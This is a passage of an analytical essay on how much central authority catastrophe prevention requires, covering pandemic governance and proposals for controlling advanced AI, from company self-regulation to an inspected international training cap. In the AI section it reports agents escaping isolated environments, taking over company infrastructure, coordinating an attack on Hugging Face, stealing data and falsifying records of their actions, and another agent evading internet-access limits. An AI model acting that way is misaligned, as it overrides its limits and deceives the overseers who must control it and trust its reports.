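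For a catastrophe that hasn't happened, even the actual result is a guess, because nobody can observe a probability. Suppose a regime leaves a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent and the best possible regime would leave 0.1 per cent. The regime scores 0.2 if the risk without any regime would have been 0.6 per cent, and 0.92 if it would have been 5 per cent. But a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent comes to about 39 per cent over a century, so even a regime that scores 0.92 may be far from sufficient.

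### Governments in emergencies

The COVID-19 pandemic confronted nearly every government with the same kind of emergency at once. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Thomas Bollyky and colleagues, 2022) compared infection and death rates in 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. Countries' preparedness scores, which mostly measure health systems and emergency plans, did not meaningfully predict either rate. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, and so did countries with less corruption.

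The researchers estimated that global infections would have been about 13 per cent lower if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 per cent lower if every country had at least its level of trust in other people. These figures assume that trust caused the difference, but trusting societies also differ from others in many ways that are hard to measure. The researchers could not explain most of the variation in infections between countries. Age alone accounted for about 47 per cent of the variation in the share of infected people who died.

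Still, the results suggest that a government's formal powers are a poor guide to what it can achieve when it needs millions of people to change their behaviour. Trust may partly replace enforcement, because people who trust officials and neighbours need less watching. But trust doesn't remove the need for central decisions. New Zealand closed its borders and kept infections very low until most people had been vaccinated. It relied on public trust and strict rules, and being an island country helped.

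In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt looked more directly at emergency powers. About nine in ten constitutions let governments take extra powers in a crisis. They compared how far constitutions favour the executive in an emergency with how many people die in natural disasters. In disasters of similar severity, more people died where the executive gained more power. This surprised them, and they think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power.

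Other explanations are possible. Countries with weak institutions or a history of deadly disasters may be more likely to write strong emergency powers into their constitutions. The severity of a disaster is also hard to separate from the quality of the response, since an earthquake does far more damage where officials have ignored building codes. The study is therefore better evidence against assuming that emergency powers save lives than for claiming that they increase deaths.

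### Power that appears only in a crisis

Stefan Schubert argues in *Crises reveal centralisation* (2023) that power is more centralised than it seems in ordinary times. He attributes the misperception to two habits of thought. In "extrapolation from normalcy", people assume that the power someone seems to have now is a good guide to the power they have in general. In "naive behaviourism about power", people count only official and easily observed actions, so they miss the threats that governments and companies avoid by not provoking someone stronger.

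His examples are the Second World War, when many governments took control of much of the economy, and COVID-19, when they curtailed both personal freedom and business. He also mentions the pressure that powerful countries put on those that wanted nuclear weapons. He thinks governments normally hold back largely because of ideology, such as a belief in liberty or national sovereignty, and set these beliefs aside when they feel threatened.

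If he is right, peacetime measures understate authority. Datasets that score formal rules would have shown almost none of the power that the United States used to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. A better measure would give each body two scores, one for ordinary times and one for what it could do within, say, a week of recognising a serious threat. Researchers could base the second on emergency laws, the staff and equipment available, and what the same body did in earlier crises.

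However, Schubert's examples mostly show hidden power in national governments, and they don't show that international bodies have any. The United States and China can't command each other, no matter how serious the emergency is. Crises can also reveal weakness, as when many governments restricted exports of medical supplies during COVID-19 while other countries urgently needed them. Hidden power is of little use if there is no time to organise a response, as Bostrom fears.

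Schubert accepts that weaker parties will see an intervention coming and try to prevent it. A company that expected the government to take over its laboratory might reassure officials, but it could also hide its work. A government's reserve power therefore depends partly on whether others have prepared for its use.

### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments also had to decide how much authority to hand over. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they gave the organisation very little power. They wrote into it that it gives the WHO's staff no authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to require measures such as travel bans, vaccination or lockdowns.

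The pandemic treaty also includes little independent checking. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that most existing tools for monitoring preparedness are voluntary or rely on governments' own reports, and that experts routinely question the reliability of the main self-assessment. Hoffman had urged governments to include enforcement if they wanted the treaty to matter.

The part of the WHO Pandemic Agreement most likely to make it self-enforcing is an exchange called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. This would give countries a reason to report outbreaks and companies a reason to accept the terms.

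Governments have not agreed on the annex that sets out those terms. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries could then share their data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, because nobody can hold an unknown user to a contract. In September, delegates were still discussing which pathogens to cover and how to choose laboratories and databases, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026).

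In mid-November, negotiators aimed to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Countries can't sign the agreement until the annex is finished, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. Even if negotiators meet their target, the treaty will open for signature almost five and a half years after governments decided to negotiate it in December 2021.

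This is fairly strong evidence that a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 does not persuade states to accept a powerful central body. A worse one might, but the pandemic also made many people more suspicious of the WHO, and a deadlier disease could do the same.

### Events outside the samples

Bostrom's threshold of deaths, 15 per cent of humanity, is about 80 times the WHO's estimate of deaths from COVID-19 in its first two years. People could behave very differently at that scale. If a disease killed a third of the people it infected, many would stay at home without an order, so trust in government might matter less for getting people to isolate. But workers would have to risk their lives to keep power stations running and food delivered, so trust might matter more for those services.

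The samples also cover a narrow range of authority. No treaty that Hoffman and colleagues studied created a body able to overpower a state, so their results can't show what such a body would do. Extrapolating from mild penalties would be a guess, since the effect of more power could level off, or reverse if states began to fear the authority more than the danger.

These studies are more useful for the ordinary parts of a prevention regime, such as getting governments to report outbreaks or persuading people to follow health advice. They give good reasons to doubt that monitoring will change much if violators face no consequences, or that emergency powers will save lives just because a constitution grants them. They are much less useful for stopping a single attacker or a surprise nuclear strike, where one failure could cause a catastrophe even if average compliance were excellent.

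## How much authority would controlling advanced AI take?

Proposals for controlling advanced AI range from promises by the companies that build it to a treaty that would put inspectors in every large AI data centre worldwide. The proposals vary this widely mainly because their supporters fear different catastrophes and make different assumptions about how much a dangerous system would cost to build.

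### Why the estimates differ

One fear is misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to help design a virus. Preventing it requires control over who can use capable models, which becomes very hard once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can then copy them. Another fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. This could begin inside a laboratory, so rules that apply only when a model is sold might come too late, and an authority would need a say over training and internal use. Others worry most about a race between states, in which each government skips safety precautions because it expects its rival to do the same, and a law that binds only one of them doesn't end the race.

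The cost of building a dangerous AI system determines how many people an authority would have to watch. If it takes 100,000 specialised chips, only a few companies and governments can build one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, so two governments could control most of it. If a laptop is enough, almost anybody could build one, and the problem resembles Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb.

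People also disagree about how large the risk is to begin with. The same article cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years. Somebody who accepts the 10 per cent figure and tolerates a 1 per cent risk needs a regime that removes nine-tenths of the risk, while somebody with the same tolerance who puts the risk at 0.5 per cent needs no new regime.

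People also disagree about whether care can make AI safe. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that nobody knows how to make it safe, including the people who would regulate it. A good safety regulator might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Scher and colleagues are right, a regulator would not know what to require and only a halt would be enough.

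### Companies and outside evaluators

The least demanding regime leaves decisions with the companies, which set their own safety rules and may let outsiders check them. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that third-party evaluators work inside the companies. They would need access to the models but no legal powers. They could help prevent loss of control, and misuse of models whose weights a company keeps private.

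AI companies did not always keep control of their own systems in 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped the isolated environments in which the company was running them. Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, writes in *Foreign Affairs* that they took over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and set up a message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, the world's largest repository of AI models. They broke in, stole private information and found a way to falsify the records of what they had done. METR, a research group that investigated the incident, found that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Trager adds that agents from other developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent, have hacked their own companies, outside businesses or governments.

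These incidents are good evidence that leading companies could not reliably contain their agents, though none was a catastrophe. The trouble at OpenAI began during testing, before customers were involved.

The companies did slow down afterwards. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei announcing that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access in September, and that the company paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model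 had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

So companies will accept some delay and lost revenue after an alarming incident, even when no law requires it. But each company chose when to stop and can choose when to restart, and no competitor was obliged to stop as well. OpenAI's pauses came only after its agents had escaped.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that partly addressed this last problem. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It shows that a government can get rivals to accept the same commitments within weeks of a scare. It is still unknown whether the companies will keep those commitments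 when doing so would make one of them lose the lead.

Outside evaluators are only useful if they are independent. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that many of the likely auditors have financial or personal ties to Anthropic, and suspects Amodei of wanting rules that hold back his competitors. The site is plainly hostile to Amodei, but public funding for evaluators would answer its objection whether or not he deserves that hostility. Zvi instead criticises Anthropic's stated hope of starting a "race to the top", in which its good practices attract staff and customers and other companies copy them. He replies that Anthropic must also stay near the front of the race to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster, and that even its own practices are "woefully inadequate".

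### National law

A national law can bind companies that don't want to cooperate. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes two proposals from the summer of 2026. Amodei modelled his on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation. Every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would need outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block a release and impose fines based on revenue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

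At the end of November Amodei went further. According to Hot Air's summary, his proposal would also let the government block training and internal use, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. This would be considerably more intrusive, but a regulator that could block only releases would have had no authority over OpenAI's agents, which got loose during testing.

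The United States government has already shown that it can block access to a model without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. Two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks.

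This is the clearest case so far of existing state power over AI. One government department withdrew a product worldwide, which fits Schubert's claim that states have more power than they usually use. It worked because the company was American, and suspending access is much easier than stopping secret training. This control was also unstable. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call such measures "presidential regulation" and consider them less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. A president with this much discretion can also restore access to a model in return for a favour. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather have Congress create an expert agency with legally defined powers.

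The main gap in national law is that it applies only within a country's borders. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee describes a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would gain from slowing down together, but each fears that if it slows down alone, the other will speed up. He cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

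Slowing down alone may be less dangerous for the United States than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and copy techniques that others have already shown to work. If American companies held back each new model for six more months, Chinese developers would have nothing new to learn from during that time, so the gap might barely change. Restricting computation would shrink the American lead, but less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computation than the last.

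On these figures, a six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up at most about a fifth of the American lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Arbel and Tokson (2026), however, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. If American and Chinese leaders came to agree with them, national laws could do much more, but few of those leaders seem to agree at the moment.

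### A standards body without inspectors

Trager thinks a binding treaty on the pace of AI is unlikely for now, and proposes an international standards body that governments could set up within months. His model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, not a treaty. The FATF assesses whether each country's laws and regulators are good enough, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fail on a grey list or a blacklist. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because a bank that mishandles a risky client may face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to clear dollar payments. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

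An AI version of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) would set standards and certify the countries that wrote them into law. It could require governments to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to make companies accept outside safety evaluations, and to allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries, so the Netherlands might withhold the machines that print advanced chips from uncertified ones, Germany the optics, and South Korea the memory. The body would also get data from companies that rent out computing power. It could act fast, as the FATF did when it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

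This takes very little central power. The body cannot override a government or enter a building. Its members impose the punishment through their own trade rules, like the sanctions that make some environmental treaties self-enforcing. This approach is best suited to dealing with misuse and with careless companies in countries with weak regulators.

The proposal's main gap is that it checks countries' laws but not their laboratories, so a government could pass good laws and still run a secret project. The FATF analogy is also less encouraging because much of the FATF's force comes from banks' need for dollars, and therefore from American power. An AI body would have to put pressure on the United States itself, as well as on China. Trager expects both to join if their trading partners do, but the Netherlands and South Korea depend on American protection and might not dare to cut off their ally.

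A larger group would have a better chance. Under LaForge and Orr's plan, which PYMNTS summarises, middle powers would use their combined markets as leverage to make companies accept independent audits and testing before release. They also want these countries to agree on red lines before a summit in Geneva in June 2027. China is building its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has 38 member countries and concentrates on helping developing countries to use AI, according to Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*. If the world divides into two groups with different standards, a country that one of them blacklists can trade with the other.

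### An agency with inspectors

An inspecting agency would look for violations itself, so it would need the right to enter data centres and companies, read training records and question staff. It would be most useful in a race between states, where each side wants proof that the other has slowed down.

Some sceptics think such proof would require tamper-proof technology that doesn't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) answers that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. It notes that on 28 July over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

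The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* calls this naive. It argues that AI gives off no gas for satellites to detect, that nobody could check companies across a country as large and authoritarian as China, and that the agency's staff would have wide discretion to decide what is too dangerous. The claim about detection is only partly right. Scher and colleagues think data centres with more than 100,000 top-end chips are hard to hide, because they are huge and use so much electricity, and that intelligence services could probably find ones a tenth of that size. But inspectors have to go inside to learn whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because satellite images can't show that.

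An inspection agency's main difficulty would be gaining access to AI laboratories. Chatham House, a think tank in London, argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods, while the United States sees no reason to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate at home. In November 2024 the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, but that agreement didn't require either of them to open its laboratories to inspectors. Even with access, an agency could miss a hidden site, as the IAEA did in Iraq, and it would still depend on governments to act on what it found.

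### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed draft treaty to stop superintelligence. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and compares hardware to Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
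| New training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Clusters stronger than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities that inspectors monitor |

The limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous. They describe the figures as guesses that need more study.

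The hardware limit fits the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster could run small experiments, but a banned training run would be very slow. A set of 16 cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own one.

Within 120 days of the treaty's start, governments would have to find all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could make new training impractical while still letting customers use existing AI. Remote monitoring through devices on the chips might take two to five years to develop.

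The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work and protect whistleblowers. Members could use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join and, if those failed, disrupt their AI projects by other means.

The United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. On the six dimensions of power, the regime would have a narrow scope, very high intrusiveness, worldwide reach and a fast emergency procedure, and it could override nearly everyone except the United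 States and China.

That exception is a serious gap. The council must agree unanimously before inspectors can demand entry to a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, stopping such an inspection takes a three-quarters vote. The draft partly makes up for this by giving American and Chinese intelligence agencies all the technical body's information and letting each country check the other independently. Neither country would be likely to sign without a veto. Refusing an inspection would itself alarm the other country, but it would still keep inspectors out of the site.

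The treaty addresses loss of control and the race between states better than any weaker regime, but it does much less about models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and some have public weights that nobody can recall. Scher and colleagues also assumed that the models of August 2025 couldn't do much to advance AI research by themselves. Amodei's call for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement suggests that this assumption may already be out of date. If so, inspectors would have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. They also accept that no government yet has the political will to sign.

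### How the hardware chokepoint wears away

All the stronger regimes depend on advanced AI needing a lot of specialised hardware, which only a few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Two or three companies make most of the memory the chips use. China is developing its own supply chain, but for now a few governments could track nearly all new AI chips.

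Chips are a less durable chokepoint than uranium. A bomb will always need a few kilograms of nuclear material, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given level of AI capability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of k every year, a thousandfold fall takes log 1,000 ÷ log k years. That is about 6.3 years if k is 3, 3.9 years if it is 6, and 2.5 years if it is 16.

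Scher and colleagues use a rate of 3, which they take from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI. That study estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. This is a yearly factor of 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The faster rates of 6 and 16 are assumptions. A factor of 6 is slightly above the top of the range, and a factor of 16 would mean a halving every three months. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities closely.

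The table shows how long it would take before a project that needs 100,000 chips today could be done with fewer. The judgements about detection come from Scher and colleagues.

| Chips needed | How hard they are to find | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 6 times | Years at 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | Close to quite difficult | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

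Progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention like that could make a hardware limit obsolete with little warning. More efficient chips would let a hidden data centre be smaller and use less electricity, and new methods might let people train one model across many small, scattered clusters.

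For these reasons, Scher and colleagues think a cap on computation will not last without limits on research. If those limits slowed the yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a thousandfold fall would take 17 years instead of 6.3. Nobody knows whether the limits would work that well. Unlike a large project, a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers might leave almost no trace.

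### One AGI project

Some people would rather have one body build advanced AI than have nobody build it, and usually want artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match humans at all mental tasks. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an exception for a single multinational consortium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares this kind of plan with others. One of the plans it covers would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory sole control of training above 10²³ FLOP, but forbid even the laboratory to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until people had found adequate safety measures.

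A worldwide monopoly needs more authority than a ban. Stopping everyone else from building AGI takes the same inspections and chip tracking as a treaty banning it, and somebody also has to govern the laboratory that remains. However, a monopoly would let humanity continue developing AI without a race and with oversight from several governments.

Another version would merge only the Western projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the case surprisingly unclear. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation might also slow that race, and competition can encourage companies to make safer products. Pooling the chips might increase the American lead over China and give the project time to pause later, but it could also prompt China to pool its own. Thieves would have fewer targets, but the remaining one would be more valuable,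 and China might try harder and earlier to steal from it. Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power, and argues that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, write that if such a project succeeded, its governing board would decide whom the AGI obeys. If the AGI then quickly improved itself, the project could gain enough of an advantage to become a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended that. They think this possibility is a reason to prefer a temporary coalition of democracies to a single company or country. To illustrate, they suppose that each country has a 20 per cent chance of having a leader who wants to seize control. If seizing control required four leaders to conspire, the chance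 that all four would want to is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the leaders go wrong independently. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that people in different democracies increasingly share political divisions, so their governments might fail together. If a common cause had a 5 per cent chance of corrupting all four at once, adding similar countries would not reduce the risk below 5 per cent.

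### Deterrence instead of a central body

States might also restrain each other without any common authority. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals have reason to fear that it will succeed or lose control of what it builds. They can sabotage the project, starting with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, bombing the data centres. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from trying.

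This requires no treaty, inspectors or world body, and it is aimed at races between great powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend different measures against terrorists, such as tracking AI chips and protecting model weights from theft.

Deterrence works only if each state can see how far its rivals have got and knows what would provoke an attack. Unlike a nuclear explosion, progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible from outside, so a government might attack a harmless project by mistake, or wait too long because its spies were wrong. If both sides have nuclear weapons, bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war, the kind of catastrophe that deterrence is supposed to prevent. The threat also depends on the hardware chokepoint, because a state can't bomb a cluster of 100 chips if it can't find it. Deterrence creates no central authority, but it leaves most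 countries with no say because only a few could carry out such an attack.

A treaty could make deterrence less dangerous. The limits in the MIRI draft would give each side a clear threshold to monitor, and inspections would give each side better evidence than spying would before it decided whether to act.

### Does a ban add much to state power?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an end to the race to superintelligence, think controlling advanced AI would add little to governments' power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they argue that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. Governments have banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear treaties without becoming totalitarian, and one more ban would be "a drop in the bucket". The ban would also apply to governments' own AI projects.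 They say it need not intrude much on ordinary people if it comes soon, while advanced AI still takes an extraordinary number of chips.

The American order of June 2026 supports Scher and colleagues on one point by showing that a government could already withdraw a leading model without new powers. They add that doing nothing could concentrate power far more, since one to ten people might control a superintelligence.

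The MIRI draft would do much more than ban a product. It would forbid people to fund, publish or teach certain research, and would let officials interview scientists and follow their careers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow mandates, transparency and shared control between countries as safeguards. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anybody thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether that is constitutional.

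How many people this would affect depends on how broadly officials apply it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching 5,000 specialists would be a modest addition to what states already do in nuclear research, but watching millions would be new in most democracies.

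Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore fairly persuasive about a ban that starts now and stops research from advancing. They acknowledge that if research continues, useful AI development might be possible on a laptop in ten years. If research made AI development three times more efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

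## When does the authority become the greater danger?

An authority that could search any laboratory and overrule any government might prevent catastrophes, but it could also cause them. Its total risk has two parts:

total risk = risk the authority fails to prevent + risk the authority creates

Adding the two probabilities is accurate enough when both are small. It also counts lasting tyranny and the catastrophe as equally bad, which is a moral judgement.

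The table applies this to three imaginary threats. All the figures are invented percentages for one century. Under each threat, the first figure is the remaining risk and the figure in brackets is the total.

| Authority | Risk it creates | Easily controlled threat | Stubborn threat | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 20 (20) |
| Modest | 0.1 | 0.6 (0.7) | 2 (2.1) | 12 (12.1) |
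| Strong | 1 | 0.3 (1.3) | 1.5 (2.5) | 8 (9) |
| Near-absolute | 4 | 0.2 (4.2) | 0.5 (4.5) | 3 (7) |

Suppose the tolerated risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. A modest authority is sufficient against the easily controlled threat, and it is safe, since the total risk, including the risk from the authority itself, is only 0.7 per cent. Only near-absolute power is sufficient against the stubborn threat, but it isn't worth its own risk. A modest authority leaves a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, which is above the tolerated level, but its total risk is less than half that of near-absolute power. No authority is sufficient against the severe threat.

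Near-absolute power is still the best choice against the severe threat, even though the authority then poses more risk (4 per cent) than remains from the threat itself (3 per cent). An authority can therefore be the greater danger and still be worth having. Extra power is worthwhile if it removes more risk than it adds. Going from strong to near-absolute power adds 3 percentage points of risk in every case, but it removes 5 points against the severe threat and only 1 against the stubborn one.

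How bad someone thinks lasting tyranny is compared with the catastrophe can reverse the answer. Someone who thought it less than a third as bad would choose near-absolute power against the stubborn threat too. Much depends on how long the tyranny would last. An earlier version of *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who distinguishes a dark age that leaves humanity's prospects intact from a dystopia that permanently destroys most of them.

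### What unchecked governments have done

The political scientist R. J. Rummel used the word "democide" for killing by governments outside combat. In *Death by Government* (1994), he put the total at about 170 million people from 1900 to 1987. He later raised his figure for the whole century to about 262 million, mainly because he decided to count the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and added more deaths in European colonies.

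Many historians think Rummel's counts are far too high. He blamed the Soviet government for about 62 million deaths. Archives that opened after 1991 recorded roughly 800,000 executions under Stalin and more than 1.5 million deaths in the Gulag camps. Famines and deportations killed millions more, but the total is still far below his. Estimates for the Great Leap Forward range from about 15 million to 45 million deaths, and scholars disagree about how many of those deaths were killings and how many were due to incompetence.

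The case against unchecked power doesn't depend on Rummel's figures. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates that the worst crimes of twentieth-century totalitarian regimes killed tens of millions of people, and perhaps over 100 million. A death toll of 100 million would be about 4 per cent of the world's population in 1950, which is below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. But no totalitarian government ruled the whole world. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, until Vietnam invaded. A world government that killed the same share of its people would kill about 2 billion, and no other country could invade to stop it.

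These governments controlled the army, the courts, the press and the food supply, while an inspectorate for one industry has almost none of those powers. Their death tolls show how bad unlimited authority can be, but not how likely a limited authority is to become unlimited.

### Caplan's estimate

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) tried to estimate the likelihood of the worst case. He gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25 per cent if it fell to one.

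A 25 per cent risk over a thousand years is about 2.8 per cent per century at a constant rate. On Caplan's figures, a lasting world government would therefore exceed a tolerated risk of 1 per cent per century even if it prevented every other catastrophe. Although he says he has never lost a night's sleep over it, he worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could persuade people to create one. He warns in a post on Econlib (2008) that "unification itself is the greater threat".

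Caplan's 25 per cent figure partly reflects the possibility that a totalitarian state creates the world government by conquering all other countries, so his 250-fold difference does not measure how much danger a voluntary union would add. A federation that democracies formed by treaty could be much safer than the average world government, though Caplan would still worry about who might take it over later.

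80,000 Hours estimates that, over roughly the next century, there is a 25 per cent chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody will then try it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt will succeed. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3 per cent. This is close to Caplan's overall estimate of 5 per cent over a thousand years, or about 0.5 per cent per century. The agreement is weak evidence, because all the inputs are guesses about events that have never happened.

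### Why a world tyranny could last

On Econlib (2005), Caplan points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks comparison with freer and richer countries helped bring about the later reforms by showing the new leaders that another system worked better. A world government would face no such pressure, as Bostrom noted of a singleton. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* emphasises that nobody could move away from it.

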